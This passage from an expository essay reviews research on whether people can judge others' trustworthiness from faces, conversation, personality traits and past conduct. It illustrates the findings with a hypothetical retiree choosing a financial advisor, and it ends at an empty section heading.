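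Siuda traced the acquaintances' success to a shortcut, the question "do I have a good relationship with this person?" The answer mediated their accuracy, meaning that it statistically accounted for the link between their judgments of others and how those others treated them. Ruth can use this shortcut just by noticing that she and Leo get along, because people who get along tend to treat each other well. It makes sense that the shortcut fails for general trustworthiness, because Ruth can't tell from her friendship with Leo how he treats strangers.

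The failure has at least two possible explanations. Acquaintances may rarely see how a person treats others, which in Funder's model is a failure of availability. Or how a person treats one partner may hardly predict how they treat the next, in which case there is little general trustworthiness to see and judges haven't overlooked anything. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to measure how consistently each person treats many different partners. High consistency would mean that judges are missing a real trait, while low consistency would mean that the premise about stable dispositions holds only within particular relationships.

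Fetchenhauer and colleagues suggest that trust can fulfill itself, because people who feel trusted may feel obliged to deserve it. This complicates how we interpret accuracy among acquaintances. Leo might be honest with Ruth partly because she has trusted him for thirty years. Her judgment of him would then be correct partly because her trust helped make him honest, whereas estimating a skyscraper's height doesn't change its height.

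Weiss, Michels and colleagues (2021) also separate the person from the relationship, distinguishing research on how people perceive the trusted person from research on whether the two people are close, have aligned interests and will meet again. There is a similar division between trust in particular people and trust in anonymous others. *Determinants of Trust*, a study of elementary school classrooms, found a correlation of only .042 between children's trust in classmates they named and their contributions to a common pool whose recipients were anonymous. Of two children picked at random, the one who trusted more classmates was also the bigger contributor about 51 percent of the time.

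### Dividing trustworthiness by what is at stake

*Advances in Understanding the Detectability of Trustworthiness From the Face* (2017) proposes further dividing trustworthiness into subdomains. Earlier studies of whether faces reveal trustworthiness had used many kinds of behavior and people, and their results were very inconsistent. The article attributes part of this inconsistency to the use of a single label. It calls for a more detailed taxonomy, which would let researchers predict when appearance is informative, estimate accuracy more precisely and identify the cues that matter in each subdomain.

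Suppose orderliness correlates .30 with repaying loans on time and zero with keeping secrets. Researchers who study loans would conclude that orderly people are more trustworthy, while researchers who study secrets would conclude that they aren't. Both groups would have measured correctly, and they would disagree only because they use "trustworthy" for two different kinds of conduct.

This differs from Mayer and colleagues' division of trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, each of which may affect many kinds of conduct. Keeping a secret, for instance, may take both benevolence and integrity.

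The proposal to divide trustworthiness into subdomains is sensible, but with enough of them, a researcher could excuse any failed prediction by saying that the study had tested the wrong one. Researchers should therefore test the taxonomy too. If repaying loans and keeping secrets are separate subdomains, two measures of repaying loans should correlate much more strongly with each other than either does with a measure of keeping secrets.

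### Hardin on interests

The political theorist Russell Hardin ties trustworthiness to self-interest. On his account, which he calls encapsulated interest, Leo is trustworthy to Ruth if he wants their relationship to continue and therefore counts her interests among his own. Trustworthiness is then specific to a relationship, so the best criterion is how someone treats this particular judge over repeated dealings. Siuda's shortcut would be sensible if Hardin is right, although it would also work if people feel goodwill toward their friends.

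The anonymous trust game is a poor criterion on this account because it removes the relationship. Most second players in Fetchenhauer and colleagues' studies split the money with someone they had no prospect of dealing with again. This is a problem for Hardin, whose definition doesn't count them as trustworthy even though they gave up $20 to honor a stranger's trust.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another objection, using the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them nearby for his sexual daydreams. He values the relationship and serves most of their interests, but he can ignore their interest in not being objectified because they don't know about the daydreams. He is reliable, yet the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew. Keller's position with Ruth is similar. He returns her calls promptly because he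 wants to keep her account, but she won't leave over a bonus she hasn't noticed.

### Hawley on commitments

In *How to be trustworthy*, the philosopher Katherine Hawley defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. She starts from the difference between distrusting people and merely not relying on them. In an illustration from the University of St Andrews, someone who doesn't rely on her friends to buy her champagne five days a week isn't distrusting them by doing so, because they never committed to buying it. Hawley's definition doesn't depend on motives, so an advisor who keeps his word out of vanity has still met his commitment.

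On this account, a good measure of trustworthiness is a record of promises kept and broken, such as repaid loans and upheld complaints. A cheating experiment also fits if the participants agreed to report honestly. The trust game fits less well because the second player never promised to return anything. Hawley allows for implicit commitments, so an experimenter could argue that accepting the money creates one, but a player who thinks of the money as winnings would disagree.

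Hawley also asks people to be careful about what they commit to. In her view, asserting something involves promising to speak truthfully, and speakers should be competent as well as sincere. So when Doyle says that she would have to look something up, she avoids a promise she might not be able to keep. If Keller is guessing when he answers immediately, he repeatedly makes such promises.

A person can avoid breaking commitments by never making any. Hawley's chapter *Trustworthiness* partly closes this loophole. Through friendship and work, people commit themselves to accepting further commitments later. An advisor who takes Ruth's account may also be committing himself to help when her circumstances change, even though no contract requires it.

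How many promises someone breaks depends partly on luck. *How to be Trustworthy* (2019), a University of St Andrews notice about Hawley's book, reports her view that people in difficult personal circumstances face greater obstacles to being trustworthy. A client with two jobs and an unreliable car will miss more appointments than a retired neighbor with the same intentions.

Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample to this account. After a navy veteran's ship sank, the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while he and other enlisted men struggled in the water. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, and he felt betrayed when they followed it. If he really trusted them, then people sometimes trust others to break a commitment.

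### A loyal friend who cheats strangers

Leo has repaid every loan from Ruth and has a key to her house. He also sells used cars and turns back the odometers before showing them to buyers he will never see again. The criteria and the philosophical accounts give different results for him.

| Standard | Result for Leo |
|---|---|
| Anonymous trust game | Keeps everything, so he scores zero |
| Trust game in which he knows his partner is Ruth | Returns half |
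| Cheating experiment | Probably cheats |
| Reports by his friends | Excellent |
| Criminal record | Clean until a court convicts him |
| Hardin's encapsulated interest | Trustworthy to Ruth, untrustworthy to buyers |
| Hawley's commitments | Trustworthy in his promises to Ruth, untrustworthy in his sales |
| Potter's full trustworthiness | Fails |

Hardin and Hawley agree about Leo so far, but for different reasons. For Hardin, friendship gives Leo a reason to treat Ruth well, and he has no such reason with buyers. Hawley looks at what Leo has told people. Leo breaks a commitment when he states a false mileage, and arguably also when he says nothing and lets the buyer read the dial.

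The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about Leo if Ruth asks him to be the executor of her will. He would serve after her death, when there is no friendship left to continue. On Hardin's account, he then has no reason to do the job honestly unless he values his ties to her family. On Hawley's account, he is trustworthy if he keeps his promise anyway, but this doesn't help Ruth predict whether he will. The odometers are better evidence for that than the repaid loans, because they show how Leo behaves when he has no relationship to protect.

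No single score can therefore measure how trustworthy Leo is. Researchers can still check whether judgments of him are accurate if they specify who is relying on him and for what. "Leo will repay Ruth" and "Leo will give a stranger an honest mileage" can each turn out true or false. This is a weaker form of realism than the four-line argument suggests, but it is enough for Funder's model.

It also affects how Ruth should use her neighbors' opinions of Keller. A neighbor who has golfed with Keller for ten years may be right that Keller looks after him. But Ruth would be a new client, so she should ask how Keller treats people he barely knows.

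## Faces: strong agreement and little accuracy

Before Ruth met either advisor, she looked at their photographs on their firms' websites. Keller's mouth turns up slightly at the corners, and Doyle looks a little cross even when she is in a good mood. Faces are a convenient test of Funder's model because two of its four steps, availability and detection, nearly always succeed. People see each other's faces whenever they meet or exchange photographs, and they notice them at once. According to Sutherland and Young (2022), people can form an impression of someone's character from a single glimpse of a photograph. So if people judge trustworthiness badly from faces, either faces have little to do with trustworthiness (a failure of relevance) or people interpret them wrongly (a failure of utilization).

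### Agreeing and being right

In *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces* (2013), Rule, Krendl and colleagues measured both consensus (whether judges agree with each other) and accuracy (whether they agree with the facts). In one of their studies, 50 students rated the trustworthiness of 46 strangers from photographs. The average ratings had a reliability of .92, so a second group of 50 students would probably rank the faces almost the same way. But any two students' ratings correlated only .20 on average. By Dunlap's formula, two students shown the same two faces would agree about 56 percent of the time on which looked more trustworthy.

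Both figures describe the same ratings. Averaging over many people cancels most of their individual quirks, and a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of 50 ratings:

(50 × .20) / (1 + 49 × .20) = .93

The strong agreement about faces is therefore agreement between averaged ratings. Sutherland, Rhodes and colleagues similarly note in *Do facial first impressions reflect a shared social reality?* that researchers built the leading models of facial impressions from averaged ratings, even though individual observers differ substantially.

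People can agree because they share a stereotype, as Funder suggested the viewers in his videotape study did. Researchers disagree about where stereotypes of faces come from. Over and Cook describe nativist accounts, which hold that people are born associating certain faces with certain traits. *The cultural learning account of first impressions* argues instead that people acquire these associations through general-purpose learning.

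### Cheaters, executives and soldiers

The 46 strangers in the photographs were undergraduates whom Rule and colleagues had tempted to cheat. Each student worked alone on a set of exam questions with a timer set to five minutes. They were told to stop when it rang, and that the student with the most correct answers would win $100. An experimenter watching through a one-way mirror saw 26 of them keep working after the bell.

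The trustworthiness ratings correlated .06 with whether a student had cheated, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same raters did better on other traits. Their ratings of extraversion correlated .30 with the students' self-ratings, and their ratings of intelligence correlated .28 with test scores, though the intelligence result fell just short of statistical significance.

With 46 faces, a correlation has to reach about .29 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. Rule and colleagues also calculated each rater's accuracy separately. The average was zero with a narrow margin of error, so it is fairly certain that people can't pick out the cheaters among these 46 students. But adding raters does little to show whether people could pick out cheaters in a different group of students.

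Two further studies examined more serious misconduct. Raters gave 15 executives convicted of fraud an average of 3.85 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, and 15 executives of similar rank 3.97. They gave 25 soldiers convicted of war crimes 4.01, and 25 recipients of the Purple Heart 4.12. The convicted group scored lower in both studies, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Rule and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other executives may have committed fraud without being caught.

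Earlier researchers had reported a large difference between the faces of America's Most Wanted criminals and those of people who had received honors such as the Nobel Peace Prize. Rule and colleagues suspected that the choice of photographs explained the difference. They compared 38 peace laureates with 38 minor celebrities who had been arrested, using a mug shot and a press portrait of each celebrity. The laureates scored 4.23 and the celebrities 3.13 when raters saw the mug shots, but 3.96 and 4.02 when they saw the press portraits. A judge who sees a mug shot is responding partly to the lighting, the occasion and the sitter's mood that day, and in Keller's website portrait these factors are favorable.

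### The average over many studies

Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) ran two meta-analyses in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*. In one, they tested whether faces rated as more trustworthy belong to more trustworthy people, and found a correlation of .14. In the other, they tested whether the people judging the faces are more accurate than chance, and found an effect of .27.

The figures for individual perceivers and for the group measure different things, so a figure twice as large does not mean that individuals are twice as accurate. A perceiver-level effect depends on how consistently people beat chance as well as by how much. If a thousand people each guess right 52 percent of the time, with hardly any variation among them, the evidence that people beat chance is overwhelming, even though each person's guesses are nearly useless as a guide.

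A single judge should in fact do worse than .14 suggests, because an average rating is free of most individual quirks. If any two raters correlate .20, one rater's judgments correlate about .45 with the average of a very large group (the square root of .20). Assuming that the quirks carry no information about trustworthiness, her accuracy is about

.14 × .45 = .06

Rule and colleagues' results for extraversion show a similar drop, from .30 for averaged ratings to about .16 for the typical rater. A drop from .14 to .06 would lower Ruth's chance of picking the more trustworthy of two advisors from about 54 percent to about 52 percent.

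Accuracy also depended on the kind of trustworthiness being judged. In the perceiver-level analysis, effects were stronger for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for agreeableness, criminality, honesty and returning money. Even for unfaithfulness, *Impressions of sexual unfaithfulness and their accuracy show a degree of universality* describes the accuracy found in earlier studies as very small. Ruth mainly cares about honesty and money, where the effects were weaker.

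Foo and colleagues conclude that accuracy this modest is unlikely to be useful in practice. They also criticize the field for unclear reporting, heavy reliance on Western participants, and research groups paying little attention to each other's work.

### Thirty-one faces and real money

In many of the earlier studies, judges had nothing to gain from being right. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, paid all participants according to the outcome and did not deceive them. They began by having 31 people at the University of Zurich play second in a trust game. The first player could send either 10 Swiss francs or nothing, and any money sent was tripled. Each second player decided how much to return to each of five anonymous partners, and the study used the average amount returned as its measure of trustworthiness.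 Second players returned 6.78 francs on average, and nine never returned anything.

The researchers photographed all 31 with neutral expressions, at the same distance and against the same background, and cropped out the hair and ears. Then 131 other people played one round as first player with each of them, seeing only the photograph.

For 75 of these players, the researchers had used software to shift the shape of each face 30 percent of the way toward a typical trustworthy-looking or untrustworthy-looking face. The odds that a player would send money were 2.7 times as high for the trustworthy-looking versions. Since both versions showed the same person, the difference in appearance must have caused the difference in trust.

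The other 56 players saw the original photographs. They also trusted people whose faces they liked, but those people did not return more. The Bayes factor was 34.5 in favor of no relationship, meaning the data were 34.5 times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was one.

They also compared the players' earnings over 31 rounds with what the players would have earned using three strategies that ignore faces, counting only the 10 francs at stake in each round.

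| Strategy | Earnings in francs |
|---|---|
| Never send money | 310.0 |
| Decide at random | 260.1 |
| Look at the faces, as the 56 players did | 257.1 |
| Always send money | 210.0 |

The players did no better than chance. They would have earned about 53 francs more if they had ignored the photographs and known only that the group's members returned less than 10 francs on average.

Players may send money for reasons other than trust, such as not wanting to seem insulting, so Jaeger and colleagues ran a second experiment. They paid 266 new participants to predict how much each of the 31 second players had returned. The cropped photographs were shown to 174 participants, and the other 92 saw versions that included hair and ears. Neither group's predictions were related to the amounts returned, with Bayes factors of 64.2 and 40.7 in favor of no relationship. In the first experiment, players'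 ratings of trustworthiness had risen very slightly with the amounts returned, but this slight accuracy didn't reappear in the second.

These Bayes factors are weaker evidence about faces in general than they seem. In the approximation the researchers used, the largest possible factor in favor of no relationship is roughly the square root of the number of observations. The first experiment had 1,736 observations (56 players times 31 faces), so the maximum was about 42. But those decisions concerned only 31 people, and if we count faces instead of decisions, the maximum is below 6. And if the true correlation were .14, a random sample of 31 people would show a correlation of zero or less more than a fifth of the time. The experiments are therefore good evidence that these players gained nothing from the photographs, but they don't rule out an accuracy as low as the one Foo and colleagues found.

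### Reused photographs and cropped hair

The main case for accuracy is *The modular nature of trustworthiness detection* (Hopfensitz, De Neys and Bonnefon, 2013), which reports that people could read trustworthiness from strangers' faces in five trust-game studies. The ability took no effort and was unrelated to intelligence. The researchers called it modular, meaning that it works by itself and people can't inspect it, and they found that conscious judgments of the same faces were inaccurate. Jaeger and colleagues put the success rate in this and similar studies at about 55 percent, where guessing would give 50. That is close to the 54 percent implied by a correlation of .14, so the two sides disagree only about whether a very small effect exists.

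Much of the dispute concerns where the photographs came from. In *Adolescents gradually improve at detecting trustworthiness*, De Neys, Hopfensitz and Bonnefon (2015) describe the source: 84 young adults who had played the trust game and recorded videos introducing themselves. An assistant who didn't know how they had played took the most neutral frame from each video. The 2013 studies used 60 of these pictures. For the 2015 study, in which 540 Belgian teenagers played for imaginary money, the researchers chose 14: two fillers, plus the six cooperators and six cheats whom adults had told apart best in the earlier studies.

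In the study by De Neys and colleagues, 13-year-olds trusted 48 percent of the cooperators and 41 percent of the cheats, while 18-year-olds trusted 56 percent and 36 percent. The researchers had chosen faces that were easy to judge, to have the best chance of detecting a change with age. Jaeger and colleagues object that results from pictures chosen this way are not independent estimates of accuracy.

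The objection is stronger because people tend to agree on which faces look trustworthy. Even if faces revealed nothing about trustworthiness, some cooperators among the 60 pictures would happen to look trustworthy and some cheats would happen to look shifty. If researchers kept only those pictures, anyone who shared the common stereotype would appear to detect cheats. The improvement between ages 13 and 18 could then just reflect teenagers gradually learning the adult stereotype.

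Cropping is the other point of dispute. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people did worse when the pictures included hair and clothing, which seemed to encourage conscious judgment, although most people preferred such pictures. But Tognetti and colleagues, whose 2013 study Jaeger and colleagues discuss, found accuracy with uncropped pictures, and only for men's faces, whereas Bonnefon and colleagues had found higher accuracy for women's. Jaeger and colleagues found none for either sex, with or without cropping. Because the conditions for the effect reversed between laboratories, chance is a more likely explanation than a subtle effect of cropping. Hopfensitz, de Neys and Bonnefon themselves concluded in a 2017 review, *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?*, that people find it harder to detect cooperators from pictures than from video or live contact.

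### Growing into a face

Any weak link between faces and honesty need not be biological. Slepian and Ames (2016), in *Internalized Impressions*, propose that people with trustworthy-looking faces are treated as honest throughout their lives, come to expect this treatment, and act accordingly. People who look untrustworthy learn to expect suspicion, so they have less reason to be honest. On this account, the face becomes a relevant cue because other people have treated it as one.

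The researchers photographed 90 business students two days before a game, and online judges rated the photographs for trustworthiness. In the game, each student drew a card marked "high" or "low," privately decided whether to tell the truth about it, and then spent two or three minutes trying to convince a partner. A truthful student earned 10 points if the partner believed the claim, and a liar earned 20. The partner gained 10 points for believing a truth and lost 20 for believing a lie. Each student played with ten partners, which gave 900 decisions to lie or tell the truth.

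The face ratings correlated .22 with how often students told the truth. A student whose face scored one point higher on the seven-point scale told the truth about 12 percentage points more often, though the margin of error ran from 1 to 24 percentage points. Before playing, students had predicted how often others would trust them and how often they themselves would be honest. Those with more trustworthy-looking faces expected to be trusted more, and those who expected more trust planned to be honest more often. These plans correlated .72 with how often they were honest.

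This pattern counts against the idea that people who expect others to believe them will take advantage of that trust. But it doesn't establish that expecting to be trusted makes people honest. A student who is honest by nature may expect trust because she knows she deserves it. Slepian and Ames suggest manipulating people's expectations to see whether their honesty changes. They also caution that the face ratings might not predict other behavior, such as cheating on a test.

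Their data may also show a failure of utilization, with people overlooking a slightly useful facial cue and relying on a useless one. Partners were more likely to trust attractive students, who were no more honest than the others. Students with babyish faces were more honest, but partners didn't trust them significantly more. The links between attractiveness and trust and between babyish faces and honesty only just reached significance, so both need replicating.

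### What a trustworthy face is worth

Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012), in *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, measured how a partner's face affects the amount of money people invest. They used computer-generated faces without hair or clothing, and made a trustworthy-looking and an untrustworthy-looking version of each. Fifteen people could invest up to 100 virtual pounds per round with partners they believed were real. They invested an average of 61.91 with the trustworthy-looking versions, 42 percent more than the 43.69 they invested with the others. In another experiment, with £5 at stake and one randomly chosen round paid out in real money, the difference was 40 percent.

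The two versions of each face were far apart on the computer model's scale, so the premium for an ordinary pleasant face is presumably smaller. Although the faces had neutral expressions, people rated the trustworthy-looking versions 5.9 and the others 3.6 on a scale from 1 (angry) to 7 (happy). Doyle, whose resting face looks cross, may be losing clients for this reason.

Rezlescu and colleagues then showed 52 people each partner's face with a summary of how that partner had behaved in past games. People invested an average of 67.39 pounds in partners with good records and 20.65 in those with bad ones. The premium for a trustworthy-looking face shrank to 6 percent, or 45.2 pounds against 42.4, so the record made about seventeen times as much difference as the face.

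People relied mainly on their partners' records, the better cue, which is mostly reassuring about how they weigh cues. A trustworthy-looking face still raised investment by about as much for partners with bad records as for those with good ones. A 6 percent premium costs an investor little, but it could cost Doyle a good deal over her career if every potential client applies it against her.

### Do people know when they are right?

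Impressions that are inaccurate on average could still be useful if people knew which ones to rely on. Suppose Ruth's impressions were worthless for nine faces in ten and very accurate for the tenth. If she felt sure only about the tenth, she could act on that impression and ignore the rest.

Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2020), in *The Accuracy and Meta-Accuracy of Personality Impressions from Faces*, tested whether people's confidence in their impressions of the Big Five personality traits matches their accuracy, using 646 raters and more than 60,000 judgments. In the first of their two studies, 223 students rated photographs of young women and reported their confidence after each rating. The student with the most accurate ratings won a shopping voucher, as did the student whose confidence best matched her accuracy. A typical student's confidence ranged from about 3 to 8 on a nine-point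 scale. But students were no more accurate when they felt sure than when they felt unsure, and the more confident students were no more accurate than the less confident ones (*r* = −.02).

The Zurich experiments gave the same result for trustworthiness, which is not one of the Big Five. Players and predictors also reported how confident they were in their estimates of how much each person would return, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

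*Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* (2025) reports that people who trust their intuition more believe more strongly that faces reveal character, and are more confident in their impressions of faces. Ruth may feel surer about Keller's face than about Doyle's, but on this evidence she has no reason to give that impression more weight.

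## Conduct, conversation and acquaintance as cues

Ruth can learn almost nothing from photographs about who would cheat her, but she might hope to learn more by meeting the two advisors. In a systematic review, Siuda found mixed evidence that people can detect trustworthiness, and little evidence that they can do it from neutral photographs. Judgments seemed more accurate when the judge had interacted with the target, saw the target in a way that resembled a meeting, or saw material that contained cues to the target's trustworthiness.

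These results fit Funder's steps. Honest and dishonest people do the same thing when they pose for a neutral photograph, so the relevance step fails. A video or a meeting also makes movement, tone and timing available. In conversation, the judge can improve relevance by asking questions.

The result about cues wasn't inevitable, because showing people more relevant cues wouldn't help if they regularly misread them. People therefore seem to judge trustworthiness poorly from photographs mainly because photographs contain few relevant cues. However, this conclusion comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, so some of them need a closer look.

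### A conversation before a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan used these payoffs in a 1993 experiment:

| | Keller cooperates | Keller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth cooperates** | $2 each | Ruth $0, Keller $3 |
| **Ruth defects** | Ruth $3, Keller $0 | $1 each |

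Whatever Keller does, Ruth earns a dollar more by defecting, and the same is true for him. Yet if both defect, each gets $1 instead of the $2 they would have gotten by cooperating.

Frank and his colleagues put 99 students who didn't know each other into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The students knew that the game would follow, and they could make non-binding promises to cooperate. Each then played with the other two and predicted what they would do. This is a harder and more realistic test than judging a photograph, because a student who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. The predictions were better than chance.

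Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, in *We can see inside*, combined that experiment with two later ones by other researchers and three of their own. The six studies had 702 participants, who made 1,368 predictions after talking for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of two to four. The pooled odds ratio was 2.19, with a margin of error from 1.34 to 3.57, so the odds of someone predicting cooperation were about twice as high when the partner later cooperated as when the partner defected. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the predictions were no better than chance.

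Accuracy varied widely between the six studies. Sparks and colleagues' first experiment gave an odds ratio of 0.90, which indicates no accuracy, and their third gave 4.00. Sampling error would explain only about a fifth of the variation between studies, so the pooled figure is an average over situations that probably differ in how much they reveal. The first experiment had the largest groups, and Frank and his colleagues had suggested that people predict better in small ones. The pooled estimate is also slightly too low, because the researchers left out players who openly said they would defect and whose partners always correctly believed them.

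### Better than chance, but not always better than a rule

How often people were right depends on how many players cooperate as well as on the odds ratio. The table converts the odds ratio of 2.19 into correct predictions out of 100, assuming that people predict cooperation about as often as it happens.

| Players who cooperate | Right by chance | Right with an odds ratio of 2.19 | Right by always predicting cooperation |
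|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 66% | 55 | 63 | 66 |
| 80% | 68 | 72 | 80 |

"Better than chance" is a weak standard wherever most people behave well, because predicting good behavior every time also beats chance. When half the players cooperate, a conversation adds about ten correct predictions in a hundred. When two-thirds cooperate, someone who predicted cooperation every time without talking to anyone would be right about 67 times in a hundred, compared with 63 for someone who talked to everyone. The margin of error for the 63 runs from 58 to 68, so the two results are too close to separate.

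The conversation still helps a judge choose between people. In the middle row, about 72 percent of players whom others expect to cooperate do so, compared with 54 percent of those whom others expect to defect. A judge trying only to maximize her score would ignore that difference and predict cooperation for both groups. But Ruth has to pick one advisor, and she would be better off with someone from the first group.

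The pooled result is equivalent to a correlation of about .19. The correlation for one person looking at a photograph was about .06, so talking to someone appears to help, though accuracy remains low. One explanation for the low accuracy is that people have become better at hiding their intentions as others have become better at reading them. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes such an arms race, which could end in a standoff or with one side ahead, so the theory alone doesn't predict how accurate people should be.

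### When nobody mentions the game

Ruth's first meeting with an advisor may consist mostly of pleasantries. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, tested what people learn from such a conversation. They put 105 students in groups of three strangers of the same sex and let them chat for ten minutes. The students learned only afterward that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others in their group. In each game, a student could keep $3 or transfer it to the partner, who would receive double. The students then guessed what their partners had done, earning $1 for each correct guess.

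The students guessed right 109 times out of 206 (53 percent), compared with the 108 expected by chance. If they had always guessed cooperation, they would have been right 66 percent of the time, since 136 of the 206 decisions were to cooperate.

Small talk may still contain relevant cues, because the experiment had another unusual feature that could have affected the guesses. The students made their own choices before they guessed, and 87 percent of the guesses matched the guesser's own choice. A student who has just kept the money may prefer to believe that her partner kept it too. In at least one of the successful experiments, participants predicted first and chose afterward. Manson and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people who had talked before an unannounced game showed some accuracy, although in one of them only the more trusting participants did.

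People who only watched the conversations on video had no choice of their own to justify. Those who learned about the game after watching were right 228 times out of 409, compared with about 210 expected by chance. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance and came entirely from people judging the opposite sex, a pattern nobody had predicted. Viewers who knew about the game in advance did no better than chance. These results are only weak evidence that overhearing someone is more informative than talking to them.

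The students also seem to have misread some cues. Manson and colleagues measured primary psychopathy, a tendency toward callousness and manipulation that many people have to some degree. Students who scored high on it were less likely to cooperate with partners who had often interrupted them or with whom they had found nothing in common. But once the researchers controlled for the partners' own choices, partners were more likely to expect cooperation from high scorers than from low scorers. Manson and colleagues suggest that high scorers are good at being charming, which would mean that their partners picked up a cue from the conversation but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

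Manson and colleagues counted how often people crossed their arms, leaned back, touched their hands and touched their faces, and found no relationship between these four behaviors and defecting. An earlier study had found that people who did these things more often gave less to their partners.

Meeting someone also adds cues that influence judgments but may not make them more accurate. In the research that Marsh and colleagues review, people found partners with wide pupils more trustworthy and rated speakers differently depending on the pitch pattern of a single "hello." These findings concern utilization and don't show that people with wide pupils return more money. Pupils also widen in dim light.

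### People who expect to feel guilty

Ruth wants to know how someone will act for ten years, so a lasting trait that predicts trustworthy behavior would help her more than a brief conversation. In *Who Is Trustworthy?*, Levine, Bitterly and colleagues (2018) propose guilt-proneness, the tendency to expect that doing wrong would make one feel guilty. Unlike guilt itself, which makes people repair harm they have already done, expecting guilt keeps them from doing harm.

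Their questionnaires describe misdeeds that nobody else knows about. One item asks people to imagine breaking the photocopier at work when nobody is around and leaving without telling anyone, and then to rate how likely they would be to feel bad about it.

In the first study, 401 adults answered such a questionnaire online and played second in a trust game. Each believed that a partner had sent $1, which had grown to $2.50, and could keep it all or return $1.25. Among people in the top quarter for guilt-proneness, 65 percent returned the money, compared with 36 percent of the bottom quarter. This comparison leaves out the middle half of the participants, which makes the gap look large. Across all participants, the correlation between guilt-proneness and returning the money was .23.

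A second study, with 139 people and lottery tickets instead of money, found a correlation of .17. In a third, 399 people could tell a partner truthfully whether a jar held an odd or even amount of money, or lie and earn more if the partner believed them. The correlation with telling the truth was .16, and 82 percent of the top quarter told the truth, compared with 57 percent of the bottom quarter. Agreeableness, the Big Five trait researchers have most often linked to trustworthiness, correlated .10 with returning the tickets and .15 with telling the truth.

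Honesty-Humility also predicts how much people return in trust games. But according to research that Levine and colleagues cite, this is because high scorers are unconditionally kind and give more whether or not anyone has trusted them. Whether the second player is responding to trust or is just generous makes no difference to the first player, who gets the money back either way. It would matter more to Ruth if she asked someone to keep a secret or give her frank advice, because a generous person might still gossip.

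Guilt-prone people behave differently from people who are simply generous. In another of the studies, they were no more likely than others to return money when the partner had kept most of it and so wasn't vulnerable. Levine and colleagues attribute guilt-prone people's trustworthiness to a sense of responsibility toward those who rely on them. A guilt-prone advisor might therefore give little to charity and still look after Ruth's account.

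The researchers also changed people's sense of responsibility. They recruited 552 people who scored in the top or bottom third for guilt-proneness and used a code of conduct to tell each person either to behave responsibly or to look out for themselves.

| | Told to look out for themselves | Told to behave responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| **Low guilt-proneness** | 39% returned money | 63% |
| **High guilt-proneness** | 61% | 86% |

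Which code people read affected their trustworthiness about as much as their guilt-proneness did. People low in guilt-proneness who had read the responsible code were as trustworthy as guilt-prone people who had read the selfish one. So Ruth has reason to find out how an advisor's firm tells its staff to behave, as well as what the advisor is like.

Levine and colleagues advise people to "trust the guilt-prone," but Ruth can't hand Keller a questionnaire and expect a candid answer. She has to estimate his guilt-proneness from what she sees. If her estimates correlated .40 with people's scores, and nothing else connected them with trustworthy behavior, her accuracy would be

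.40 × .23 = .09

That is hardly better than judging from photographs. A trait that predicts trustworthiness well when researchers measure it can still be a poor cue for people who haven't measured it.

### What someone did last time

Past behavior avoids this problem because a judge can use it without first guessing at a trait. The students who played after small talk each made two decisions, one toward each partner, and more than 90 percent treated both partners the same way. Of the 88 students for whom Manson and colleagues report the full breakdown, 54 cooperated with both partners, 28 defected on both, and 6 did one of each. A judge who predicted that each of these students would treat the second partner like the first would have been right 93 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for a judge who always predicted cooperation.

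The table below ranks this cue against the others. Only the guilt-proneness figures come directly from a study. The rest are estimates or were converted from results reported in other forms, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the judge has to go on | Correlation with how the target behaved |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes of small talk before an unannounced game | about .01 |
| One person's impression of a photograph | about .06 |
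| A conversation before an announced game | about .19 |
| The target's score for guilt-proneness | .16 to .23 |
| How the target treated another partner in the same game | about .85 |

The last figure is close to the highest we could expect. The students made both decisions in one sitting, about two strangers they had just met at the same time, and many may have simply made the same choice for both. A record from five years ago, when Keller worked for another firm and managed smaller accounts, would predict Keller's conduct today much less well. The result does suggest that people treat different strangers consistently, so trustworthiness may be partly a general disposition and not only loyalty to particular people. But it doesn't show whether people treat strangers as they treat friends. Leo, who cheats the people who buy his cars, treats his friends differently.

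In repeated games, a player's record is also easy to misread without the partner's record. Most people in these games are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the other player to do so. Suppose Leo cooperates with Maya in the first round, she defects, and he defects in the second. Someone who saw only the second round would call him untrustworthy, though he might well cooperate with a partner who had treated him better. Similarly, if a former client complains that Doyle stopped returning his calls, Ruth should ask whether the client had stopped paying Doyle.

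People seem to recognize the value of past conduct. The investors in Rezlescu and colleagues' experiment relied far more on a partner's record than on his face. People even use records too slight for them to recognize as records. Marsh and colleagues describe experiments in which faces on a screen looked either toward or away from the place where an object was about to appear. People judged the faces that reliably looked toward it to be more trustworthy.

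The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is too thin to show whether acquaintance helps, though it should, because it combines conversation with a record of conduct. In one experiment, the few participants who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly. In another, such participants were right 70 percent of the time, compared with 74.5 percent expected by chance. Sparks and colleagues point out that people who know each other well can use that knowledge to cooperate or to deceive. Siuda's better results with acquaintances concerned how partners would treat the judge, which is mostly what Ruth wants to know about an advisor.

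### Why temptation reveals more than politeness

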